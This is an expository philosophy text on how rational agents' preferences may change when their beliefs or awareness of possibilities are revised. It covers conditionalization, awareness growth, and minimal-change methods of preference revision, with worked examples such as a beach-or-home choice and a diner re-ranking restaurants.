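# Rational Preference Change When an Agent's Picture of the World Is Revised

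## What theories of rational preference require at one time, and what they leave open

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what she chooses. Its normative branch sets out conditions that a rational agent's attitudes should meet, nearly all of which concern her preferences at a single moment. But preferences change, often because the agent has revised her picture of the world by learning a fact, thinking of a possibility she had missed, or giving up the categories in which she used to think. The theory of rational preference change concerns whether her preferences before such a revision limit the preferences she may hold after it.

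Steele and Stefánsson give a historical case in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with possibilities one has not thought of. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative. Its contribution to climate change played no part in the comparison, since few people knew before the 1970s that emissions were doing such harm. An official who favoured coal and then learned of the greenhouse effect would have had a reason to switch to hydropower. It is less clear whether it would have been irrational for her to keep preferring coal, or what would have been wrong with her switching for no reason at all.

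### Preference and utility

A preference relation ranks alternatives by how much an agent wants them. A ⪯ B means that she finds B at least as desirable as A. She strictly prefers B when A ⪯ B holds and B ⪯ A does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Two basic requirements are completeness (for any two alternatives A and B, A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A) and transitivity (if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C).

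Philosophers dispute both completeness and transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think that rationality governs only the judgments an agent actually makes and does not require her to have a view on every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking any other requirement. This weaker requirement is more useful for an agent who has just thought of a new possibility and has not yet decided what she thinks of it. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which holds that an agent with intransitive preferences can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off for certain.

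Theorists also disagree about what preferences are. Many economists identify them with dispositions to choose. Most philosophers take them to be judgments that one thing is more desirable than another, which explain choices. The philosophers' view is better suited to questions about preference change, because a judgment can rest on reasons, and we can ask whether those reasons still hold after the revision.

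A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. If only the order of her preferences matters, any numbers in the right order will represent them. To capture strength, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries. Suppose an agent ranks a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then offer her a lottery between the two and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets 3/4. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have got 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

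Because the utility scale is arbitrary, an agent's utilities can differ from Monday to Tuesday even if her preferences haven't changed. Reading such a difference as a change in preference is a mistake, but it is a worse one to assume that equal utilities mean equal liking. As is familiar in decision theory, preferences alone give no way to compare two people's utilities, since one may find every option wonderful and the other find every option dreary while both rank them alike. The same is true of one person at two times, so a utility of 5 on both days represents the same degree of liking only if something besides her preferences ties the two scales together.

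### Credence, and a choice between beach and home

Outside the casino, the agent is not given probabilities and has to use her own credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. If she is rational, her credences should obey the laws of probability. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the outcome will occur.

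In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home and finish a television series. She has no trustworthy forecast. She can think of only two kinds of weather, sunny and clouded, but she suspects that she has left one out, so she adds a catch-all for whatever she may be missing. An onlooker might see that the missing weather is mist. Her credences are 0.4 for sunny, 0.4 for clouded and 0.2 for the catch-all. The original example has no utilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

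| | Sunny (0.4) | Clouded (0.4) | Catch-all (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Home | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The beach comes to 4 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 5.4, home to 5, and she prefers the beach.

Thoma notes that tables of this form, with actions as rows and states of the world as columns, have been standard since Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954. Savage distinguished states, which are the features of the world that the agent is unsure of and cannot control, from outcomes, which are what she ultimately cares about, and acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to each state. The agent's credences in states and utilities for outcomes together determine her ranking of acts. Her ranking of outcomes therefore serves as her fundamental preferences, which do not depend on her other preferences and beliefs. Her ranking of beach and home depends on these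 fundamental preferences and on her beliefs about the weather.

Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, has no such layers. Both belief and desire attach to propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. In place of utility each proposition has a desirability, which is an average over the ways in which the proposition could be true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are those ways, then

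Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the agent's credence in pᵢ given p. Going to the beach has no influence on the weather, so her credence in sun given that she goes is still 0.4, and the desirability of going is again 5.4. But she can now have preferences about the weather too. Suppose she thinks herself as likely to go as to stay, whatever the sky does. Then sunny weather has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and clouded weather one of 3.5. Savage's ranking covers acts, and the weather is not an act.

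Jeffrey's theory has two drawbacks. It requires the agent to assign credences to her own acts, much as an outside observer would. It also does not by itself mark any preference as fundamental, because any proposition can be divided into finer ones. Anyone asking whether an agent's fundamental preferences have changed must therefore take that distinction from elsewhere.

### One relation, one set, one time

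What licenses all these numbers is a representation theorem, a proof that one can describe preferences obeying certain axioms as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is the easiest to state. Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery that one can build from them, including lotteries with other lotteries as prizes. Let an agent's preference relation over these lotteries be complete and transitive, and let it satisfy two more axioms:

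- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good in her eyes as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, then swapping A for B as one prize in a lottery, with its chance and everything else left alone, never makes the lottery worse in her eyes.

Then there is a utility function on the outcomes, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

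Savage proved a stronger result, in which the credences are also derived from the preferences. Independence has well-known critics, because many people violate it in choices that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s and do not seem irrational. That dispute can be set aside here because Savage, Jeffrey and their critics are all concerned with a preference ordering "at a particular point in time", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

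The axioms apply to preferences held at one time, so an agent can satisfy them every day even if her preferences reverse from one day to the next. Suppose she prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, and the only other things she ranks are lotteries between the two. On Monday she ranks the lotteries by their chance of yielding A, and on Tuesday by their chance of yielding B. Each day's ranking follows expected utility, with a utility of 1 for the option she prefers that day and 0 for the other. By the converse half of the theorem, each ranking therefore satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Strictly preferring A to B and B to A at the same time would be a contradiction, but she never does that. Similarly, someone who prefers B to A on Monday, C to B on Tuesday and A to C on Wednesday doesn't violate transitivity on any day, provided that her other preferences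 each day are consistent with that one.

Why she switched doesn't matter either. Tuesday's ranking is equally coherent whether she switched because of a blow to the head or a reliable weather report.

Writing time into the alternatives does not close the gap. Economists have long studied preferences over streams of consumption, in which a meal this year and the same meal next year count as different goods. But the date is when the meal is eaten, not when the agent holds the preference. An agent may rank the same dated meals one way on Monday and the opposite way on Tuesday.

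The theorems also take the set of alternatives as fixed. The states and outcomes in Savage's theory may be read as all the logically possible ones, those an outside modeller recognizes, or those the agent herself recognizes. The last reading is the natural one if the theory is to describe her reasoning, and then the set can grow when she thinks of something new. Suppose that mist first occurs to her on Tuesday, adding "beach in mist" to Monday's list. Before anyone can ask whether she has kept her old preferences, they must decide which of Tuesday's alternatives correspond to which of Monday's. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action assume states and actions fixed in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a model without those assumptions, for cases in which unforeseen possibilities come to light or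 no measurable change of belief accompanies the change of preference.

In the beach example, the beach leads by only 0.4, so a small change can reverse the preference. Any one of three changes would level the options at 5: moving 0.05 of credence from sunny to clouded, lowering the utility of a sunny beach from 10 to 9, or finding that the beach in the unnamed weather is worth 1 instead of 3. A larger change of any of these kinds would make her stay at home. Someone who sees only that she has stopped preferring the beach cannot tell which change occurred.

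Even a fuller record of an agent's preferences may not settle what she believes. Under Jeffrey's axioms, the same preference ordering can fit two credence functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. Savage's theorem does yield a single credence function, but only on the assumption that expected utility is the right way to describe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that another formula might fit the same preferences and describe her psychology more accurately, though they judge the expected-utility reading the better explanation. Anyone judging a change in her preferences therefore needs some evidence of her beliefs besides her rankings, and her own account of them would be an obvious place to start.

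### Actual, planned and predicted change

Every axiom above is a synchronic norm, meaning that it constrains an agent's attitudes at one time. A diachronic norm constrains how attitudes at one time relate to attitudes at another. The best-known candidate is conditionalization, a rule for credences. It requires an agent who learns a proposition for certain to then believe everything else to the degree that she previously believed it given that proposition.

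Suppose the agent hears on Tuesday, from a source she trusts completely, that it will not be sunny. By the rule, her credence in clouded rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and her credence in the catch-all rises to one third. The beach is now worth about 2.3, and she prefers to stay at home. This change of preference is orderly because she likes each outcome as much as before, and her other new credences and her new preference follow from the change in one belief.

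Philosophers disagree about what such a rule governs. Steele and Stefánsson think the standard reading is probably that it governs the actual change from Monday's attitudes to Tuesday's. It is then a diachronic norm, and we could not detect a breach by looking at a single day. Others doubt that rationality makes demands across time at all, and prefer to read the rule as a norm on plans. On Monday the agent can settle what she will prefer if she hears that there will be no sun, and the rule would require this plan to fit what she thinks on Monday. That is a synchronic norm, since the plan and the preferences it must fit belong to the same day. Steele and Stefánsson also offer a more deflationary reading, on which conditionalizing is just what it means for one's credences to be stable, and an agent who does not conditionalize may be worse off without being irrational.

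Brian Hedden, whom they cite, goes further and denies that any norm directly governs changes of credence. On his view, a rational agent's credences fit her evidence at each time, and conditionalization is a by-product. This view seems harder to extend to preferences, at least fundamental ones, because evidence may fix how likely sun is but seems not to fix how much someone should enjoy a sunny beach.

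An agent can make a faultless plan on Monday and drop it for no reason on Tuesday without breaking any synchronic norm, as long as her Tuesday attitudes are coherent with one another. Only a further requirement to carry out one's plans would rule this out, and that requirement is diachronic, so anyone who rejects diachronic norms has to accept this result.

A predicted change is different again. On Monday the agent may foresee that by Tuesday she will prefer home, without intending or approving of the change, perhaps because she knows how she feels after a long day at work. A norm for this case would concern how her present preferences should relate to the ones she expects to have, which is the subject of reflection principles. It would also be synchronic. Plans and predictions can easily differ. Ulysses would have liked best to hear the sirens unbound and sail home, but he foresaw that once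 he heard them he would want to stay.

An agent may suspect that she has overlooked something. If mist has never occurred to her, she cannot plan her response to mist in particular. She can still have a view on how her ranking of beach and home is likely to change once she learns what she overlooked, much as a traveller can expect delays without knowing their cause.

The question of what rationality requires when preferences change is several questions. An agent might rank the beach above home on Monday and home above the beach on Tuesday, with each ranking coherent and consistent with her beliefs that day. Can the pair of rankings itself be irrational? If not, could it be irrational to plan on Monday to switch, or to prefer the beach on Monday while foreseeing the switch? An argument that settles one of these questions need not settle the others. For example, it might be foolish to plan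 a certain switch because a bookmaker could profit from the plan, but not foolish to have made the switch when nobody had planned or foreseen it.

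## Identify the kind of change

To judge the agent's switch from beach to home, one must first find out how it came about. Four questions will sort most cases, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Did she only learn that something she had already considered is true?
2. Did a fundamental preference change?
3. Did she start to consider new possibilities, and do these divide her old ones (refinement) or lie outside them (expansion)?
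4. Did she replace her old categories with others?

A single change can be of more than one kind. An official in Iceland who switched from coal to hydropower because of the greenhouse effect would have had to conceive of the effect first and then come to believe in it. Only the second step is ordinary learning, and she might have handled one step well and the other badly.

### Learning about familiar possibilities

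In the simplest case, the agent's preference changes only because her beliefs do. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2024) gives the example of a choice between two lottery tickets. At first you do not care which one you get. Then you learn that the winning number is 12345, the number on the left-hand ticket, and you prefer that ticket. You wanted a winning ticket all along, so conditionalizing on the news is enough to give you the new preference.

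For a change to be of this kind, the agent must already have considered what she learns. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility in a decision only if she could take it into account without first gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, she is unaware of possibilities that nobody has yet conceived and also of those that have merely slipped her mind.

The beachgoer who hears that there will be no sun learns something in the ordinary way, because she had already considered whether there would be sun. If she hears that there will be mist, and she had never considered mist, she has no earlier credence conditional on mist to adopt. Anyone who treated this as ordinary learning would fault her for breaking a rule she could not have followed.

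### Fundamental and derived preferences

Strohmaier and Messerli call your preference for the left-hand ticket derived, because it rests on a preference for winning and a belief about which ticket wins. A preference is fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, supports it in this way. Your preference for winning supports your preference for the left-hand ticket in two ways. It justifies that preference, and it also grounds it, which means that it determines the preference without being an earlier cause of it. If you want a winning ticket and believe the left-hand one is the winner, you already want the left-hand one. Strohmaier and Messerli assume, optimistically by their own account, that justification and grounding go together in a well-functioning mind. If someone's preference for Bowie over the Bee Gees grounded her preference for studying mathematics over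 sociology, and she knew of nothing that connected them, her agency would have broken down at that point.

One finds a fundamental preference by asking the agent for her reasons until she has no more to give. Their example is a woman who prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Her childhood love of a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* may have caused this preference, but she does not prefer the smell as a means to anything else.

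We cannot tell whether a preference is fundamental from its content alone. Some people want to obey God's commands because they want to do good and believe that God commands it. Others want to do good because they want to obey God and believe that he commands it. The two groups may rank every action the same way but react differently to losing their faith. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived, as when someone values democracy for its own sake and as a check on corruption. If she learned that democracies are just as corrupt as other states, she would lose one reason for preferring democracy but would still prefer it.

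Information can also change a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The letter caused the change without giving a reason for it, since it taught the person nothing about parties that made them less attractive. The change is therefore fundamental, even though it began with news. A judge who went by the timing would class it as derived and search for a belief that explains it, though none does. A judge can also make the opposite mistake. If the beachgoer stays at home because she misread the forecast, a judge who attributes the switch to taste will miss an error that someone could point out to her.

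Not everyone accepts that there are fundamental preferences. The economist Ken Binmore used "intrinsic" for preferences that nothing the agent could learn would change, and the philosopher Richard Bradley replied that we should do without them. Even wealth and good looks lose their appeal if they will make others envious enough to kill us. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this because they let information change fundamental preferences. They also argue that if every preference rested on another, the chain would be either infinite, which a finite mind cannot manage, or circular. In a circular chain, someone might prefer philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance.

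The argument against circles is the weaker part, because someone who thinks attitudes can support one another will not object to a circle. This matters little here because, as Strohmaier and Messerli note, one could instead picture a network of attitudes and, following Bradley, ask whether a change in it began with a belief or a desire.

### Can information explain every change of taste?

Some economists have thought that the answer to the second question is always no. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so that apparent changes of taste are really changes in information or circumstances. But as Callahan (2001) points out in a critical column with the same title, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would ordinarily just say that her tastes had changed.

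Addiction and fashion look like hard cases for the proposal, and Stigler and Becker addressed both. They suggested that an addict has a steady taste for euphoria, which she produces by taking heroin. They assumed that consuming euphoria now reduces her stock of "euphoria capital", so that she later needs more heroin to produce the same amount. They also assumed that her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that she goes on wanting nearly as much of it when it takes more heroin to produce. She will then take more and more heroin although her tastes have not changed. With fashion, the steady taste is for social distinction. A jacket with shoulder pads once brought distinction and no longer does, so someone who gives hers away may want just what she wanted in the 1980s.

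A model can fit behaviour without being the right account of it, and Strohmaier and Messerli think the heroin story is a poor account. Heroin interferes with the brain, so if preferences are mental states that the brain realizes, it would be surprising if heroin changed none of them. Growing up and pregnancy are less dramatic physical changes that plausibly alter preferences too. Stigler and Becker gave no reason to think that these causes don't affect tastes.

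Stigler and Becker also claimed that no other approach was as general or as powerful. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because a model that allows tastes to change includes constant tastes as a special case. A more charitable reading is that assuming stable tastes is simpler and keeps economists from explaining every puzzle by inventing a change of taste. Bradley replies that economists may have to invent changes of belief to keep tastes fixed, and that these may be just as ad hoc and no better supported by evidence.

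Franz Dietrich and Christian List object to the general strategy of dividing the alternatives so finely that their ranking can stay fixed, then attributing every apparent change of taste to new information about which fine-grained alternative is on offer. They point out that the changes must then satisfy all the constraints of Bayesian learning, including dynamic consistency, the willingness to carry out the plan one preferred at the start. The strategy also makes the agent's mind very complicated, since the agent must have beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of alternatives than any real person seems to think about.

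These replies count against explaining every change of taste as the result of new information, but that explanation may still be right in particular cases, and fashion may well be one of them. A judge should therefore look for a change of belief before concluding that someone's taste has changed. With the jacket, she could ask whether its owner would wear it again if shoulder pads came back. If so, the owner probably never disliked the look.

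### Refinement and expansion

The third question concerns possibilities that are new to the agent. In Steele and Stefánsson's main example, you are deciding whether to keep renting your flat or buy one, and you care about making ends meet. At first you consider only whether your rent will rise. Then you realize that your landlord might sell the flat, which would leave you homeless if you had not bought one. Later you hear that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would matter only if you buy.

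| Stage | What you consider | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Rent or buy; the rent rises or does not | 4 |
| After an expansion | As before, but the landlord may also sell | 6 |
| After a refinement | As before, but each possibility in which you buy divides by interest rate | 9 |

To make the difference exact, they describe each possibility by listing the basic propositions true in it, as in "buy and rent higher", and define its length as the number of propositions listed. In a pure expansion, the agent gains possibilities and none gets longer. In a refinement, at least some get longer. For example, "buy and rent higher" is replaced by "buy and rent higher and interest higher" and "buy and rent higher and interest the same or lower".

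Suppose you preferred renting, but now prefer to buy because it occurred to you that the landlord might sell. Someone who still has your original list of outcomes in mind will see that you like each one as much as before and think a rise in rent no more likely. They may conclude that you are fickle, when in fact you now recognize a possible outcome of renting that was not on the list.

Refinement can also be mistaken for a change in how much you want an old outcome. If the thought of higher interest rates puts you off buying, you now value "buy and rent higher" less than you did. But you may dislike debt as much as you always have, and just not have had it in mind when you first valued that outcome.

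### Is awareness growth always refinement?

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson denies that expansion ever occurs. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a poetry collection. She has never heard of short stories. If she realizes that poems may be in verse or in prose, everyone agrees that she has refined an existing possibility. If she comes to think of short stories, most writers say she has added a new one.

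De Canson argues that an orthodox Bayesian should say that in this case too, our reader has refined an old possibility. On the orthodox view, the proposition that always gets credence 1 represents what is necessary, and that does not change when someone hears of a new genre. The view also requires anyone with credences in some propositions to have credences in their negations and combinations. Our reader must therefore already have a credence in the catch-all "neither a novel nor poems". When she thinks of short stories, she divides this into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, awareness growth always means distinguishing possibilities that one used to lump together.

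The usual objection is that nobody could rationally assign a probability to a catch-all, because nobody knows what is in it. De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. If the reader knows only that her friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, but she might have no idea how likely a novel is compared with poems. So an ordinary proposition can be harder to judge than a catch-all.

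Steele and Stefánsson grant that an agent can have a credence in something very abstract. They object that a full catch-all has to cover every possibility she has not thought of, and she seems to have no grasp of the whole from which to subtract the possibilities she has thought of. Some agents also do not suspect that they are missing anything. A modeller could still assign such an agent a catch-all with credence 0, but that would describe her thinking from a wiser person's perspective, and Steele and Stefánsson want rules for her own reasoning. They accept a more modest catch-all for agents who expect to discover something, a case that bears on how to plan for anticipated growth in awareness.

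The two sides disagree partly about the purpose of modelling an agent. De Canson shows that an orthodox Bayesian can, and must, treat all awareness growth as refinement. But this is no evidence that someone who has never wondered about other genres has an attitude to them. The gap between the model and the person's actual attitudes is wider for preferences than for beliefs. A friend's taste for experimental writing makes it more likely that the book belongs to some other genre, but the reader can infer little from it about how much she will enjoy the book.

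Anna Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, suggests that in many everyday cases we have attitudes to possibilities we are not thinking about. In her example, you are staying with your friend Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and wonder which of them it is. Then the singer shouts to the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. If this is your first visit and the place looks communal, you will be mildly surprised that there is another tenant. If you have stayed in their cosy flat many times, you will be astonished. The other tenant had not occurred to you in either case, so Mahtani infers from the difference in surprise that your earlier attitudes differed. She does not extend this to radically new concepts. Where Mahtani is right, what looks like awareness growth may be closer to ordinary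 learning, and the agent's surprise is a clue to the agent's earlier attitudes.

When judging a change, it is useful to know whether the agent had left room for possibilities she might have missed. The beachgoer had a catch-all for them, with a credence of 0.2 and a utility of 3, so when she thinks of mist, we can treat her as dividing that catch-all. Someone who had put all her credence in sun and cloud expands her possibilities when she thinks of mist. A judge who assumes that this second agent also had a catch-all may fault her for departing from a view she never held.

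### Does the old preference still have the same object?

Mahtani's flat example also raises a problem for the distinction between refinement and expansion. Suppose the singer has not shouted, and it merely occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Until then, you treated "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as the same possibility. Your new possibilities refine "the landlord or a tenant", since "a tenant" now divides in two, but they expand "the landlord or Bob", since they add another tenant. The change came from a single thought, and we cannot split it into a refinement and an expansion.

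If you are waiting for the shower in this example, you might prefer that a tenant is in it rather than the landlord, because Bob is quick. After the new thought, you no longer care which it is, because the other tenant may take an hour. You have kept your old preference if it was about Bob but lost it if it was about tenants. Your earlier ranking doesn't settle which it was, because you had no reason then to distinguish Bob from tenants in general.

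One reply is that "a tenant is singing" expresses a new proposition once your awareness has grown. Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions, a rule for keeping attitudes to the same propositions steady would have nothing to apply to. Steele and Stefánsson allow one proposition to correspond to different sets of possibilities at different stages of awareness. "A tenant is singing" would then be the same proposition throughout, though it first covered only Bob and now covers two people. De Canson counts it as an advantage of the refinement view that every old proposition survives, so the question does not arise. But the difficulty remains. If "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" were distinct propositions for you from the start, then "a tenant other than Bob is singing" was also a proposition for you, and your awareness has not grown. If they were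 one proposition, it survives as "Bob is singing", and your word "tenant" has come to mean something wider.

Your reasons are a better guide. You preferred Bob because you wanted a quick shower. Mahtani's companion case has the same structure but suggests the opposite verdict. You expect a fair coin to land heads or tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then it occurs to you that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you had bet on tails, you wanted tails whatever the picture, so a toss that shows Stonehenge gives you what you wanted.

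### When old categories give way

In all the cases so far, the agent's old alternatives survive in some form. The last question is whether she has given any of them up. Steele and Stefánsson mention a believer in homeopathy who discovers that it has no effect beyond the psychological, and so strikes it off her list of physical treatments. They say that dropping a concept may be the right way to describe some rational learning, but their model covers only growth. If the believer had always thought that homeopathy might be useless, ordinary learning would describe her change of mind well enough.

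An example from physics involves a more thorough change of ontology. Someone in the nineteenth century might want two lamps, one on Earth and one near a distant star, to light at the same moment rather than five minutes apart. She then accepts special relativity, according to which the same two flashes can be simultaneous for one observer and five minutes apart for another who is moving relative to the first. Her two alternatives therefore no longer exclude each other.

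Someone who called this a refinement would expect her to keep ranking "same moment" above "five minutes apart", and would find her inconsistent when she could not. We might say instead, in the spirit of de Canson's view, that her old propositions were about absolute simultaneity, and that she still has them but now believes they are impossible. Her ranking then stays intact, but she can no longer use it to make choices.

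She could adopt a successor preference, such as that the lamps light at the same time by clocks on Earth. If she wanted the flashes to be simultaneous for some further purpose, perhaps so that people watching from Earth could time a signal, she could choose the successor that serves that purpose. If she wanted simultaneity for its own sake, she has no such basis for choosing, and it is hard to say whether any new preference would be a continuation of the old one.

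## Bring the remaining preferences into line after one has changed

Once we know which preference changed and how, we can ask what the change requires of the others. In an example from Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* (2011), a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant (A) to a Bangladeshi one (B), and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one (C). Then she samples the Afghan and Chinese menus and comes to prefer C to A. She cannot just add this preference to her old ones, because she would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. If she wants a complete ranking without ties, she has three options: C over A over B, B over C over A, or C over B over A.

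Each of these satisfies every axiom for preferences at one time, so consistency alone does not determine which she should adopt. Most of the methods below add a postulate that she should change no more than she has to. That postulate does not follow from the axioms, so these methods show only what she would do if she accepted it, not that an agent who changes more is irrational.

### Hansson's method

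In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted the AGM model of belief change to preferences. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials give the model its name, proposed it in 1985. In AGM, someone who accepts a new belief gives up as few old beliefs as she can while staying consistent.

Hansson represents an agent's state of mind by a set of preference relations. The agent holds a preference only if every relation in the set contains it, so the set allows for preferences she has not settled. Suppose the diner remembers that she liked one of A and B better than C, but forgets which. One relation in her set ranks A above C and another ranks B above C. She then holds that A is better than C or B is better than C, without holding either in particular, which a single relation could not represent.

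He distinguishes four operations on such a state:

- Revision: the agent acquires a preference, such as C over A.
- Contraction: she gives up a preference, perhaps without acquiring the opposite one.
- Addition: she starts to consider a further alternative, such as a restaurant that has just opened.
- Subtraction: an alternative drops out, as when a restaurant closes.

Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, likewise separates revising one's attitudes from extending them to new prospects, which raises problems of its own.

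The diner's change is a revision. Hansson requires her new state to contain the new preference, be consistent, and otherwise resemble her old state as closely as possible. One way to measure resemblance is to list the ordered pairs in each ranking, writing AB for "A over B", and count the pairs that appear in only one list. Her old list was AB, BC, AC.

| New ranking | Pairs lost | Pairs gained | Distance |
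|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | BC, AC | CB, CA | 4 |
| B, C, A | AB, AC | BA, CA | 4 |
| C, B, A | AB, BC, AC | BA, CB, CA | 6 |

The count rules out C, B, A but leaves the other two rankings tied. Grüne-Yanoff treats them as two equally good solutions. Since a state in Hansson's model can contain several relations, we could also include both rankings in the diner's new state. She would then prefer C to A and have no settled view about how B compares with either. But she would still hold that either A is better than B or B is better than C, because each ranking contains one of these preferences. This seems to describe someone who knows she must give up one of these preferences but has not decided which.

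If we allow rankings with gaps, she could also hold only the preference for C over A. She would lose three pairs and gain one, which again makes four changes. So counting changed pairs does not favour reversing an old preference over suspending judgment.

To break ties, Hansson adds a priority index, a set of alternatives that the experience has "loosened". We first compare the candidate rankings only by how they order the alternatives outside the index, and we count all the pairs only if they still tie. If the Chinese menu delighted the diner, C goes into the index. That leaves only A and B outside it, so she keeps A over B, giving the ranking C, A, B. If the Afghan menu disappointed her, A goes into the index and she keeps B over C, giving B, C, A.

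An index that contains only B does not help, because the remaining pair is A and C, which has to change in any case. The index also does not help if she has reassessed both A and C, since that leaves only B outside it. It breaks the tie only when we know that she has reassessed just one of these two restaurants. Her old ranking does not contain this information, so a judge has to find out how the change came about.

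No index selects C, B, A. That ranking reverses every pair, so it can never do better than the other rankings on the pairs outside the index, and it does worse when all pairs are counted.

### Is the smallest change the right one?

Grüne-Yanoff defends minimal change with a principle of conservatism: an agent is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with her others until her reasons against it are at least as good as her reasons for it. He argues that revising preferences is burdensome and that stable preferences are valuable.

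The exception for reasons makes the principle more permissive than Hansson's method. Suppose the diner ranked the restaurants A, B, C by the richness of their food, with A the richest, and an illness has since given her a taste for light meals. She first notices that she now prefers C to A. Her reasons now support the ranking C, B, A, which is the furthest from her old one, and she would have no reason to keep A over B. Conservatism permits this reversal because she has lost her reason for the old ranking, but Hansson's method excludes it.

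Grüne-Yanoff's own example of such a reason is less convincing. He imagines that A and B are very similar, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef. Coming to prefer C to A might then be a reason to prefer C to B as well, and he concludes that C, B, A is the most coherent result. But C, A, B also puts C above both, and it keeps her preference for A over B. The similarity of A and B is therefore a reason to choose C, A, B over B, C, A, but not a reason to reverse her preference between A and B.

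If the diner moves to C, B, A without any reason, we can fault her only by a principle that forbids unnecessary changes, because her new ranking is consistent. Grüne-Yanoff takes conservatism to be such a principle, but he states only that she would be justified in keeping her other preferences, which doesn't mean she would be unjustified in dropping them.

Which change is minimal also depends on what we count. Besides pairs, Grüne-Yanoff considers the number of alternatives whose desirability has to change and the total size of those changes. In the diner's case, if the restaurants are evenly spaced in desirability, the total size is the same for all three new rankings. If the new ranking is B, C, A, then A falls two places and the others rise one each, for a total of four. If it is C, B, A, then A falls two places and C rises two, also a total of four, so by this measure reversing the whole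 ranking is no greater a change than moving one restaurant.

With four alternatives, A, B, C, D, and a new preference for C over A, there are twelve possible rankings. All three measures count C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D among the closest, and all three count the full reversal among the most distant, but they disagree about some of the others:

| New ranking | Pairs | Alternatives reassigned | Total size of change |
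|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | Not closest | Among the closest | Not closest |
| C, B, A, D | Not closest | Not closest | Among the closest |

To get B, C, D, A, she only needs to move A to the bottom, but this reverses three comparisons. To get C, B, A, D, she swaps A and C, which are near each other in her old ranking. Grüne-Yanoff favours counting reversed comparisons because he thinks the effort of revising depends on how many comparisons have to change. This may be true of someone who remembers her preferences as comparisons, but someone who remembers a score for each restaurant could get B, C, D, A by changing one score. He grants that counting reassigned alternatives makes most sense for someone who remembers scores, so the argument from effort does not support the same measure for everyone.

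### Bradley's rule for changes of belief and desire

Cadilhac and colleagues follow Hansson in revising preferences consistently and with as little change as possible, but they object that his model leaves out how preferences interact with beliefs. They describe a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking, and a peaceful life to one in which her friends nag her. She believes that smoking will normally lead her friends to nag her, and she decides that peace matters more. Her two preferences conflict only because of this belief, so a method that used the preferences alone would leave both unchanged. Revision can also make a preference conditional instead of removing it. The smoker would still rather smoke if her friends were going to nag her anyway.

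*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) builds on Jeffrey's theory and gives conditional preferences a central role. Bradley notes that a change of belief can affect preferences in two ways. If I learn that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack and white does not, I may come to prefer red because I now expect something different from drinking it. Or suppose I plan to take my children to the park if I can leave work early, and I hear that it will not rain. Leaving early becomes more attractive, although the forecast has not made leaving early more likely or changed what it would lead to.

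When an agent learns something for certain, and the news affects her only through its content, she can adopt her old conditional preferences. A guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat, can phone to ask which it is and then follow the preference that applies. For Bradley, a conditional preference is the agent's present attitude on the supposition that the condition holds, not a prediction of the attitude she would have if she found out that it did.

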